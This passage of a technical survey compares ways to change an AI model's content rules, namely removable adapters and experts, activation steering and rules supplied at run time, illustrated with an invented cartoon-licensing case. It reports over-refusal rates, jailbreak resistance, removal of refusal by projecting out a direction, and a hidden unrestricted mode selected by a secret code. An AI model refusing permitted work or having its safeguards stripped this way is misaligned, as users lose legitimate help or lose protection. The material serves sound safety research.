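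AdapterSwap's retriever chose the right adapter only 69% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. These errors are less serious than those of O3's detector, which can release prohibited content. AdapterSwap excludes the forbidden adapters before the retriever chooses, so a wrong choice only makes the answer worse. The base models may still have seen some of the same pages in pretraining, and excluding an adapter doesn't remove anything they learned from them.

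*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses larger modules, which can learn more. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain several alternative networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The developer first trains a 7-billion-parameter model on public web text and gives each data owner a copy. Each owner adds one expert and trains only that expert and its entry in the router on their own data. The developer then collects the experts into one model.

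The developer can remove the influence of an owner's data by deleting that owner's expert and router entry, because no other weights were trained on the data. When Shi and colleagues left out the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news, and its other results hardly changed. While an expert is in use, though, the model can reproduce some of that expert's training text. In an extraction test on mathematical documents, the combined model reproduced 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on them.

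One optional step weakens the guarantee. After combining the experts, the developer can tune the whole router on public examples that resemble the owners' data. The developer finds these examples with classifiers trained on the owners' data, so an owner's data can still affect the remaining router entries after its expert is removed. For strict removal, the developer would have to repeat the tuning without that owner's data or skip the tuning. Skipping it lowered the average score over 31 tasks from 52.4 to 51.3.

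Separate training also lowers performance somewhat. A smaller version of FlexOlmo with four datasets averaged 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but used twice the computation. With equal computation, and therefore half the data, joint training scored 46.3. If an owner would otherwise withhold its data, the fairer comparison is with the public model alone, which scored 36.9.

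### Why the developer has to plan ahead

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight, so no part of the finished model belongs to a single data owner. FlexOlmo's experts are separable because the rest of the model was frozen while each one trained. They work together only because each owner trained an expert alongside the same frozen public expert. The four-dataset version scored 38.8 without this shared expert during training and 46.7 with it, under otherwise similar training.

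Other designs create the separation during pretraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserves some weights for labelled data that the developer may later want to remove. Examples with that label can update only the reserved weights. On all other examples, the model runs with those weights set to zero, so it learns to work without them. The developer can remove the material after training by permanently setting the reserved weights to zero. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several modules, one per data label, so that one trained model can offer different users different capabilities.

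Isolating knowledge in removable modules works less well when the model has already been trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts from a finished model and tries to move hazardous knowledge into new, removable experts. When training only restricted which weights could change, the paper's measure of the target knowledge left in the ordinary weights was 68.4%. The full method, which also trains the old experts to forget that knowledge, lowered the measure to 64.3%. Removing the new experts also removed knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

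A weakness of planning ahead is that the developer has to label the data, and so decide early which of it might become a problem. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, object that labels for pretraining data are ambiguous and hard to obtain, and that fixed domains limit the model. EMO routes all the tokens in a document to experts from the same pool, which lets groups of experts form without labels. Keeping only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject lowered EMO's scores by about one percentage point, compared with ten for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model.

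EMO is designed to save memory, and its experts are grouped by subject, such as mathematics or health. A licence covers one owner's files, which may be spread across many subjects. Dropping a group of experts would therefore remove a lot of other people's material and probably leave some of the owner's. Handling contracts and erasure requests requires labels that identify where the data came from, even if they are inconvenient to collect.

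### Many modules at once

Modules that work well alone can perform badly when combined. Fleshman and colleagues averaged the two or three adapters that their retriever ranked highest. With Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 2.4 for one adapter to 19.5 for two and 25.8 for three. The correct adapter was among the top two in 86% of cases, yet averaging two adapters gave higher perplexity than withholding the correct one and using the next best alone, which gave 15.2. With Gemma-7B, perplexity rose from 3.1 to 588 and then 1,456. MOSAIC and FlexOlmo avoid the most severe failures by training modules to work together, but this makes it harder to add a module that another team trained without that preparation. Krishna and colleagues never combined more than two modules.

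Storage needs depend on the type of module. FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters with eight experts, so each owner adds about 4 billion. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces some of the full-size experts with low-rank adapters attached to the public one, which take far less space. Running several experts also increases the computation for each user request. A version of FlexOlmo with three active experts needed 2.5 times the computation of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

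Testing becomes the larger burden as modules accumulate. If a developer can switch twelve modules on and off independently, there are 4,095 possible combinations, and running 500 test prompts on each would produce about two million outputs to check. Few services need every combination. A developer with two types of account and three sets of national rules uses only six and can block the rest, but must still retest up to six whenever a module changes.

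### The list of active modules as a record

A log of which modules were active for each request is strong evidence about which training data could have influenced the output. If only one module was trained on an owner's files and the log shows that it was inactive, the output can't have drawn on those files. An auditor still needs records of what data each module and the base model were trained on.

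The log is much less informative for suppressing modules. It may show that O3's adapter was loaded, but the adapter's effect depends on the weight the detectors assigned to it for that input, so the developer has to log the weight too. MOSAIC's log would show that the alcohol tokens were active, but not whether they cover a recipe for coq au vin, because the tokens are lists of numbers that nobody can read as a rule. An auditor would have to consult the training examples or test the model to find out.

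The log may be false. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders cannot be sure which model a company runs after unlearning. They suggested cryptographic proofs that every answer came from the altered model, but had not built them for O3.

### Two sets of modules for Captain Brindle

These experiments all used language models, so applying their results to Brindle's image generator involves some guesswork. For the first rule change, the developer could train an adapter that suppresses Brindle and a detector that activates the adapter. This suits the studio's request, which concerns only outputs. But if the detector fails to recognise a badger with a raincoat and a telescope, the user gets Brindle at full quality.

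Isolating Brindle before pretraining would have been a stronger solution, but it wasn't possible because the studio was not yet a partner and the developer had no reason to label the studio's pictures. Even with labels, the rest of the model would have learned what Brindle looks like from fans' photographs of Brindle toys, as CommonCanvas did with Mickey Mouse.

When the licence begins, the developer can train a second adapter on the 200 approved drawings. Subscribers get only this adapter, and everyone else gets only the suppressing one. The system should never load both for the same request, since their effects would conflict. The developer then has two combinations to test.

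The ban on alcohol and weapons is harder to express. MOSAIC's combinations add prohibitions together, so activating the alcohol tokens would block every request about alcohol, including a subscriber's still life with a wine bottle, even though the licence prohibits alcohol only when it appears together with Brindle. The developer would need a module trained on that combination, with pictures of Brindle alone and of alcohol alone as permitted examples.

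When the licence ends, the developer deletes every copy of the drawings adapter and gives subscribers the same modules as everyone else. Approved pictures of Brindle from every angle would also be ideal for improving the detector, but a developer that used them that way would have to delete the improved detector too. It could then return to the version from the first rule change, which it trained before the drawings arrived.

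## Experiments that steer a model's activations

Activation steering shifts a layer's activations in a chosen direction, which is a list with one number per activation. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) notes that a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, also shifts activations in one fixed direction, but by an amount that depends on the input.

### Finding and applying a direction

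The usual method compares two sets of prompts, one that brings out the content or behaviour and one that doesn't. Let h be a layer's activations on a prompt. In the standard formulas, which Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, set out,

v = average h on prompts with the content − average h on prompts without it,

d = v / ‖v‖.

Dividing v by its length gives d a length of 1. The developer can then add the direction with a chosen strength α, or subtract it:

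h′ = h + αd, or h′ = h − αd.

Alternatively, the developer can project it out. The product d·h measures how far h extends along d, and the system removes exactly that much:

h′ = h − (d·h)d.

Suppose a layer has two activations, though real layers have thousands. Two prompts asking for Captain Brindle give (5, 4) and (7, 2), and the same prompts with an ordinary badger give (2, 0) and (4, −2). The averages are (6, 3) and (3, −1), so their difference, v, is (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8).

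A new prompt gives h = (5, 5), so d·h = 7. Projecting out d gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along d. Subtracting 5d instead gives (2, 1), which still has a component of 2 along d. A prompt about a lighthouse gives h = (4, −3), so d·h = 0. Projection doesn't change this activation, but subtraction moves it to (1, −7). A fixed subtraction therefore changes the activations for every request, including those unrelated to Brindle.

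### Personal preferences and PCMS

An innocent question about historical revolutions can produce a violent answer that some readers would rather avoid. *Inference-Time Personalized Safety Control via Paired Difference-in-Means Intervention*, a paper accepted at ICLR 2026, steers a model away from content that a particular user doesn't want. The details here come from an unofficial summary by the website Papernotes. The method treats activations as the sum of a topic, an unwanted quality and random noise, and the paper compares three ways to isolate the unwanted quality:

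- **ILCS** (instance-level contrast shift) takes one unwanted text and one acceptable text on the same topic, and subtracts the activations of the second from those of the first. This needs little data, but the result is noisy and specific to that topic.
- **UMS** (unpaired mean shift) subtracts the averages of two unmatched sets. Averaging reduces the noise. But if the unwanted texts are mostly about wars and the acceptable ones about cookery, the direction will partly represent war, however many texts the developer adds.
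- **PCMS** (paired contrast mean shift) averages the differences over many pairs, each on a single topic. The topic cancels within each pair, and the variance of the noise falls in proportion to the number of pairs.

PCMS and UMS do the same arithmetic, because an average of differences equals the difference of the averages. The advantage of PCMS comes entirely from the choice of matched examples.

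At run time, PCMS steers only when the activations are unusually close to those of unwanted examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average scores over four categories (violence, politics, sexuality and mental health) were:

| Method | Usefulness (1–10) | Unwanted content (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 8.51 | 3.36 |
| Examples in the prompt | 8.09 | 2.86 |
| ILCS, better of two versions | 7.57 | 2.51 |
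| UMS | 5.80 | 1.43 |
| PCMS | 7.95 | 1.73 |

PCMS also worked on Mistral-7B, where it cut the score for political content from 4.05 to 1.88, and on a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Llama. Accuracy on school mathematics changed by about 0.1 percentage points. GPT-4o gave most of the scores, but human raters' scores fell similarly, from 3.52 to 1.79.

Unlike MOSAIC's control tokens, which can only make a model refuse, PCMS still gives the user an answer. But an average of 1.73 on a scale that starts at 1 means some unwanted content remains. That may be acceptable for a personal preference but not for a legal ban.

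### Conditional steering and rules

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, separate the decision to steer from the steering itself. Their method, CAST, uses two directions. A condition vector c represents a kind of prompt, such as hate speech, and a behaviour vector v represents a response, such as refusal. The system computes

h′ = h + f × αv,

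where f is 1 if the prompt meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. To decide, the system measures how closely h lines up with c, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (parallel), and compares the result with a threshold. If c were the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the example above, the Brindle prompt would score 0.99 and the lighthouse prompt 0.

Lee and colleagues extracted their vectors with principal component analysis, a method related to the difference in means. With CAST, the language model Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, and 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.0%. Applying the refusal vector without a condition raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

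Developers can combine conditions into rules:

- **Or:** refuse if the prompt is about hate speech or asks for a legal opinion.
- **Not:** refuse unless the prompt is about health. The developer makes this rule by reversing the comparison with the threshold, and it also blocks subjects that were not in the training examples.
- **Allow:** if the prompt is about a given subject, subtract the refusal vector, so that the model answers questions it used to refuse.

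The third rule loosens a boundary, which few of the methods in earlier sections can do without going back to an older model. But when Lee and colleagues removed some refusals and added others at the same time, the new refusals often became less effective. Removing a refusal also doesn't teach the model where the new boundary lies, which was the difficulty OpenAI's engineers had with erotic content.

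Conditions work best for subjects that are distinct from other subjects. Restricting a model to hate speech blocked other subjects more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions, because legal questions overlap with more of what people ask.

### Side effects and unpredictable results

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé) distinguishes three things that steering should preserve: unrelated abilities, behaviour closely related to the target, and that related behaviour when prompts change. Standard tests of general ability cover only the first.

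Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, examined the second. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful requests that the model had actually answered. They then steered the model and tested each request along with 19 harmful variations and 10 harmless prompts that shared its wording or structure. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, were:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | General knowledge (MMLU) |
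|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

CAST barely changed the MMLU score, but the model refused almost three in ten of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Lee and colleagues found far less over-refusal, probably because they used ordinary harmless instructions, while Canesse and colleagues deliberately chose difficult ones. Neither figure predicts the rate on a live service, which depends on how often users ask borderline questions. The rate also depends on the model. With AlphaSteer, which limits its steering to protect ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-3B refused 92.5% of the harmful prompts and still answered 94.2% of the harmless ones.

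Developers will find it hard to predict which directions will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how well steering worked and how much the activations differed between the two sets of prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of steering varied widely within and between datasets, and that more elaborate prompts for finding the direction didn't clearly help. A developer therefore has to test the outputs after every change, even if computing the new direction took minutes.

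### Several directions at once

Directions can interfere with each other when a system adds them. *ORBIT* (2026) measured the angles between directions for different writing styles in one layer. The directions for "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46, so adding both at full strength would push the activations 1.46 units along each direction instead of 1. For "concise" and "expert", the cosine was −0.45, so the push would fall to 0.55. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that simply adding directions works reliably if the developer chooses a suitable layer and strength for each one, although it tested only three attributes.

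Experiments with image generators are closer to Brindle's case. These models build a picture over many steps. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) computes a direction for each layer and step from 50 pairs of prompts, one with a character and one without. It steers the layers through which the prompt influences the picture, and only in the parts of the picture where the character seems to be appearing. It suppressed Mickey Mouse even when the prompt said "a mouse from Disneyland", a prompt on which two competing methods failed.

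Cartoon characters share features, so suppressing one can damage another. In tests reported in *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), steering away from Sonic turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog. To prevent this, *RASteer* computes directions for the characters that the model should keep, and removes most of what the unwanted character's direction shares with them. When Snoopy was the character to be suppressed, removing all of the shared part left him recognisable.

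They then suppressed three characters in Stable Diffusion, adding one at a time. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an image classifier still recognised the requested character:

| Suppressed so far | Snoopy | Mickey | SpongeBob | Pikachu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Snoopy | 10.8 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Snoopy and Mickey | 10.8 | 20.4 | 97.9 | 99.2 |
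| Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob | 13.3 | 34.2 | 5.4 | 99.6 |

Steering left Pikachu, which the model was always meant to keep, intact. With one of the fine-tuning methods tested for comparison, recognition of Pikachu fell from 80.4% after the first character was blocked to 41.2% after the third. But adding SpongeBob to the blocked characters made steering less effective at blocking Mickey. Stronger steering suppressed the blocked characters more thoroughly but also changed unrelated pictures more.

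This sequence only tightens the boundary, and none of the steering experiments here loosens a rule and later tightens it again. Steering needs such a test less than retraining does, because the weights never change. A developer can recover exactly the earlier system by restoring its directions, strengths and thresholds, however many changes were made in between. A new combination of directions still needs testing.

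### Whether a direction survives a model update

Fine-tuning can undo the effect of steering. Glass and colleagues tested this with directions built permanently into the weights of five language models. Projecting out the direction for refusal cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. Further training on example answers raised it to 61%, even though only about 0.1% of them were refusals. A second kind of training, based on scores from a reward model, left the rate at 7%.

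The edit was almost unchanged in both cases, so the models were apparently refusing through another mechanism. A developer who only checked that the edit was still in the weights would wrongly conclude that it still worked. Glass and colleagues recommend steering at run time where possible, because the developer can then recompute the direction after each update.

A direction found in an old version of a model may still be useful in a new one. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that directions that improve mathematical reasoning in most cases kept some of their benefit when transferred between related versions of Qwen and Llama models. But *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that applying a direction at run time to a model already trained with it removes the gain. Neither result concerns prohibited content, where a direction that keeps only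 some of its effect could let the model produce what the rule forbids.

### Cost, access and records

Changing a model's boundaries by steering takes little time. Lee and colleagues could reproduce most of their experiments within an hour, and spent most of that time searching for the best layer and threshold. Steering also adds little computation to each request.

The developer can switch steering off immediately and get back the original model at full quality. Steering, like a suppressing adapter, can therefore meet only an output target.

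Steering also requires access to the model's activations (*Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, 2024). A company that uses a model through another company's interface usually lacks this access, so it would have to ask the provider to steer the model, or use a filter or written rules instead.

The records are precise but hard to interpret. A CAST rule for Hermes 2 Pro consists of two sets of numbers and an instruction to steer when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. As with MOSAIC's tokens, an auditor can't tell from these numbers what the rule prohibits. The developer should therefore also keep the written rule, the prompts behind each direction and the test results.

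Two techniques give an auditor more information about how a model is steered. Gaintseva and colleagues replace the prompt's signal with the steering direction alone and generate an image from it, which shows roughly what the direction represents. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adjusts the steering strength for each token, so a log could record where the system intervened and how strongly. Neither technique would show whether the direction covers a borderline case.

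### A direction for Captain Brindle

For the first rule change, the developer could write 50 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they ask for Brindle or for another cartoon badger in a raincoat. If the second prompt in each pair asked for a landscape, the direction computed from the pairs would also represent badgers and raincoats in general, and steering would suppress those too. The developer would also compute directions for similar characters that it wants to protect.

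Steering alone probably wouldn't satisfy the studio, so the developer would also need a filter. If steering worked as well on Brindle as it did on Snoopy, about 108 of every 1,000 requests for the character would still produce a recognisable picture. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) found that reliable suppression required steering both the part of an image generator that processes the prompt and the part that draws the image. Uploaded film stills are a further risk because they may reach the model by a route that neither steering direction covers.

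The licence is easier to accommodate because the developer can switch the direction off for subscribers, who then get Brindle at the original quality the same day. The ban on showing Brindle with alcohol or weapons requires an "and" condition. CAST could in principle express this, but Lee and colleagues demonstrated only "or" and "not", and only in language models. The model would still need an adapter or fine-tuning to learn the telescope from the 200 drawings.

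When the licence ends, the developer switches the direction back on for subscribers. If the developer has updated the generator in the meantime, it should first recompute the direction without the studio's drawings and repeat the tests.

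## Experiments with models trained to follow rules supplied at run time

Spec-conditioned training keeps rules as ordinary text that the generating model has learned to follow, whereas steering vectors and control tokens store them as numbers that nobody can read. Developers also train written rules into a model's weights, but then editing the text has no effect until they retrain the model.

### Rules absorbed into the weights

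OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught written rules to its o-series models, which reason at length before they answer:

1. Train a model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, and collect answers in which the model's reasoning refers to them.
3. Delete the system prompts from these examples, and fine-tune the model on what remains.
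4. Train it further with scores from a reward model, a separate model that rates answers and, in this case, can read the rules.

In step 3, the model has to recall the rules because their text is no longer supplied. OpenAI found that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the rules) better than GPT-4o and refused fewer acceptable requests.

If a rule changes, the developer has to generate new examples and repeat the training. OpenAI's process needs no human-written answers, which makes each round cheaper, but it still requires retraining and is just as hard to reverse. An auditor who reads the current document also can't be sure that the model learned that version.

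### Controllable Safety Alignment

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, accepted at ICLR 2025, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) put the rules in the prompt and train the model to follow them. They call the rule text a safety config. One config, for a game studio, allows graphic fights with blood and dead bodies but prohibits severed limbs.

Zhang and colleagues' training method, CoSAlign, has to teach the model to use the config. If every training example about violence ended in a refusal, the model could do well without using the config at all. They therefore pair each prompt with several configs, some of which allow the content and some of which don't. They sort risky content into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations. A config can allow any subset of these, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. They put each combination into ten hand-written templates, producing 2,560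 different texts.

For each prompt and config, they collect answers from GPT-4o and from a copy of it that they had fine-tuned to stop refusing. A language model then judges each answer, and the answer gets an error score:

error = 0.1 × (allowed risk categories it contains) + 3 × (prohibited categories it contains) + 1 if it doesn't address the request.

Suppose a user asks how to steal someone's identity, and the config allows financial crime but not privacy violations. A full answer contains both kinds of content, so its error is 0.1 + 3 = 3.1. A refusal has an error of 1, so it is the preferred answer. If the config allowed both categories, the full answer's error would fall to 0.2 and it would be preferred instead. The prompt and the answers are the same in both cases, so the model can only learn the difference from the config.

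Zhang and colleagues built 122,000 such pairs. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The second stage mattered most for prohibitions. After the first stage alone, 17.2% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were helpful but broke the config, compared with 5.2% after both stages.

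### Scoring a model that should sometimes refuse

To measure how well a model follows its config, Zhang and colleagues give each answer a helpfulness score h from 0 to 1 and a safety score s of +1 if the answer obeys the config or −1 if it doesn't. The CoSA-Score is the average of h × s.

Take four invented requests to the game studio's model:

| Request and answer | h | s | h × s |
|---|---|---|---|
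| Asks for a sword fight; gets a good one | 0.8 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Asks for a battlefield with dead bodies; gets a refusal | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Asks for a severed arm; gets it | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Asks for a severed leg; gets a scene with a wounded leg instead | 0.6 | +1 | 0.6 |

The score is (0.8 + 0 − 1 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.1. If the model had refused the third request, the score would be 0.35. A model that refuses everything scores 0.

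The score also lets a fully helpful answer that follows the rules cancel out one that breaks them. A game studio might accept this, but a court would not. For a legal ban, the rate of prohibited answers is more useful than the score.

### Results on seen and unseen configs

The main test had 3,200 prompts and eight configs. Three of these allowed content that Zhang and colleagues had left out of training: drugs, sexual content and weapons. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

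| Method | Seen configs: score | Helpful and allowed | Helpful but prohibited | Unseen configs: score | Helpful and allowed | Helpful but prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Config in the prompt | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Config and five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| CoSAlign | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |
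| CoSAlign, then the model checks its own answers | 0.368 | 45.5% | 3.0% | 0.274 | 36.6% | 4.0% |

CoSAlign roughly doubled the scores that prompting achieved, and much of the gain carried over to kinds of permission the model had never seen. But most of the improvement came from answering more requests, and the share of prohibited answers rose to nearly three times the rate with prompting and examples. A developer mainly worried about over-refusal would welcome this result, but one who could be sued over any prohibited output might prefer the untrained model.

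The average score on four standard tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 75.2 to 74.3. Training a low-rank adapter instead of all the weights worked less well, scoring 0.280 on configurations seen in training. Learning to follow rules may therefore need more capacity than a small adapter provides.

Zhang and colleagues also had two specialists in testing AI systems draft realistic configs, and settled on five, with 40 prompts each. A human annotator judged 77.0% of the CoSAlign model's answers helpful and allowed, and 8.0% helpful but prohibited. The figures were 64.5% and 23.5% for a version of Llama that had been fine-tuned but not trained to refuse, and that was given examples in the prompt. One config, for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, prohibited alcoholic drinks. When asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the CoSAlign model wrote about a bar that served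 juice, coffee and tea.

### Who may edit a config

Anyone who can write the config can loosen it, so Zhang and colleagues don't let ordinary users write it. An authorised person, such as a safety expert at the game studio, submits a config. The model's provider reviews it, changes it if necessary, and returns an interface to the model with the approved config built in. The studio's users reach the model only through that interface.

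A user could still try to override the config in an ordinary message. One defence is to train the model on an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions take priority over the user's. This protects the config from tampering but doesn't by itself teach the model to follow a complicated one. GPT-4o-mini, which Zhang and colleagues believe had this training, scored 0.281 without a config, 0.251 with one, and 0.222 with a config and five examples.

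### A reward model that reads the rules

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, accepted at ICML 2026) addresses an earlier stage, the training of the generator. Developers often train a generator with scores from a reward model whose safety criteria are fixed. When a rule changes, they usually collect new human judgements, retrain the reward model, and then retrain the generator. The paper's Configurable Safety Reward Model takes the rule text as input and scores answers against it, so developers can skip the first two steps. They still need to retrain a generator that was trained on the old scores.

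To make the reward model sensitive to small changes in a guideline, Jiang and colleagues have a language model list kinds of violation within a category, such as severed body parts within violence, and rank them by severity. The language model then writes stricter and more lenient versions of the guideline, which prohibit more or fewer items on the list. They train the reward model on the same conversation under both versions.

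Guidelines rewritten to be more lenient sometimes caught more violations than the stricter versions. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested each pair of stricter and more lenient versions on real conversations, and kept it only if they were confident that the stricter version caught over 95% of what the lenient one did. When they checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand, 85% were in the intended order. A developer's edit meant to loosen a rule may likewise tighten it in practice, and the developer can only find out by testing it.

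The reward model reached an F1 score of 94.6% on Zhang and colleagues' five realistic configs. F1 is high only if a system catches most violations and raises few false alarms. The reward model scored 75.8% on DynaBench, another set of changeable rules. These scores measure how well the model judges answers, and judging an answer is easier than writing one that obeys the rule.

### Fixed modes

A developer can also train several behaviours into one model and select among them with a short code. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (AAAI 2026), Si, Sun and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to answer each risky prompt in one of three ways: constructively and safely, without any restrictions, or with a refusal. A random string of characters in the system prompt selects the behaviour. The unrestricted mode is for the developer's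 own safety testing.

In tests on five English datasets, the constructive mode produced constructive answers 95.8% of the time, and the refusal mode refused 88.6% of the time. The unrestricted mode produced unsafe answers only 67.8% of the time, partly because some prompts were harmless. The model didn't default to the unrestricted mode when given a wrong code. Its safety score, in which a safe and constructive answer earns full marks and a refusal earns half, fell from 97.5 to 90.8 with a random code and to 94.0 with no system prompt.

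The same approach worked for national rules. A code for American or Chinese policy selected the rules the model had learned for that country, and the combined model did about as well in each language as a model trained for that language alone.

Short codes take almost no time to process, and users can't easily guess them. But a code has only the meaning it acquired in training, as with MOSAIC's control tokens. If China changed one clause of its policy, the developer would have to produce new examples and retrain the model. With a free-text rule, the developer can write a combination that nobody anticipated, but the model may misinterpret it. Fixed modes therefore suit boundaries that switch among a few known positions. They also leave an unrestricted mode inside a model that the public uses, protected only by a secret string.

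### Classify first, then act

PACT, described in *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026), combines a permanent global policy with an editable user policy that ranks below it. The global policy is trained into Qwen3-8B and covers subjects such as child sexual exploitation, terrorism and biological weapons. The user policy is supplied in the prompt. It defines further kinds of risk and assigns each one an action: comply, guide the user towards something safer, or refuse.

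Before answering, the model writes out its decision:

1. It checks the request against the global policy. If it finds a match, it guides or refuses, and never consults the user policy.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a matching label in the user policy.
3. It reads off the action for that label and answers accordingly.

The training data also include user policies that try to permit something the global policy prohibits. In these examples, the model refuses anyway.

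Si and colleagues tested PACT on 5,361 requests about five kinds of risk that were absent from its training, assigning "comply" or "guide" to each request at random. On requests assigned "comply" where the global policy didn't intervene, PACT had a CoSA-Score of 0.885, compared with 0.541 for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. On requests assigned "guide", PACT scored only 0.228, below gpt-oss-20b's 0.309. The test may have favored PACT, because its developers generated the requests with the same in-house model that wrote much of PACT's training data.

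Without the written decision, PACT's average score on this test fell by 58%, from 0.557 to 0.234. The drop was smaller on Zhang and colleagues' realistic configs, from 0.680 to 0.640. However, Si and colleagues left out the 21 prompts that were partly allowed and partly prohibited, on which Zhang and colleagues' model had performed poorly.

The written decision may also help an auditor tell whether PACT wrongly refused a request because it chose the wrong label, looked up the wrong action, or got both right but failed to carry out the action. However, the model has to write extra text for each request, and a wrong label leads to a wrong answer.

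### How well recent models follow an organisation's rules

Developers often rely on a general-purpose model to follow rules in its prompt, without training it specially to do so. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models this way. They generated policies for 30 imaginary companies, with about 29 rules each, and put each company's full list in the system prompt. They then wrote 900 requests that each involved several rules. Each request had a checklist of what the answer had to include and avoid.

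For five of the models, they also split each request into parts that involved only one rule. The error rates on these simpler requests were between 2.4% and 4.2%. On the combined requests, they were between 15.9% and 49.3%. The length of the request made little difference. The error rates of all nine models on combined requests, in percent, were:

| Model | All combined requests | Answer one part and omit another | Check a condition before answering |
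|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.9 | 13.2 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.3 | 14.3 | 26.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.3 | 19.5 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0 | 21.2 | 35.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.9 | 24.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 42.9 | 37.9 | 48.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 43.9 | 37.4 | 57.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 46.7 | 40.9 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.3 | 46.4 | 49.7 |

A typical mistake was to follow one rule and neglect another. Suppose a shop's chatbot may describe the shop's products but may not give personal medical advice, and a customer with diabetes asks about a lunch option. The chatbot should describe the lunch without giving medical advice. It can fail by doing both or by refusing to do either.

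Liu and colleagues designed the requests to expose failures, so these rates do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. When they had a language model write requests directly from the list of rules, the error rate on two models was only 4.0%, compared with 31.9% for their full method. However, the automatic judge missed about 30% of the errors that people found, and rarely raised a false alarm. Combined requests are also common in real use, where 47.6% of 1,000 conversations with deployed chatbots involved more than one policy. These conversations went wrong about three times as often as the others. The public chatbots of Tampa, Denver and Seabrook got 44 of 90 answers wrong when Liu and colleagues tested them with their method.

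Models enforce prohibitions less reliably when users try to get round them. In *COMPASS* (2026), Choi, Lee and colleagues gave seven models lists of what an organisation allowed and prohibited. The models handled over 95% of legitimate requests correctly, but refused only 13% to 40% of the prohibited requests designed to be difficult. These models would have been adequate for a company that wanted to keep its chatbot on topic, but not for one that had promised a studio that the chatbot would never produce a prohibited picture.

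Both tests compare different organisations' rules, but neither changes a rule and repeats the same request. The training in PACT and in Zhang and colleagues' work comes closer to that, but neither repeatedly tightens and loosens a single rule. Since the weights stay the same, later edits should do no more damage than the first. However, a developer could keep adding exceptions to the text until the rules interact in ways that nobody has tested.

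### What editing the text cannot do

Rules supplied at run time do not remove knowledge from the model, so they can meet only targets for what the model outputs. They also cover only what their author manages to describe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method excludes unwritten cultural norms, and many product decisions depend on examples that are easier to recognise than to define.

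Earlier training can override a permission given at run time. A public prosecutor's config allowed discussion of how attackers choose their victims, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still refused to suggest why all the victims in a case were male college students of colour, while the CoSAlign version answered. Removing the old refusals is a poor solution because the model then gives more prohibited answers too. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to stop refusing, the share of its answers on seen configs that were helpful and allowed rose from 32.8% to 51.9%, but the share that were helpful and prohibited rose from 0.8% to 24.1%. OpenAI's engineers had the same difficulty with erotic content.

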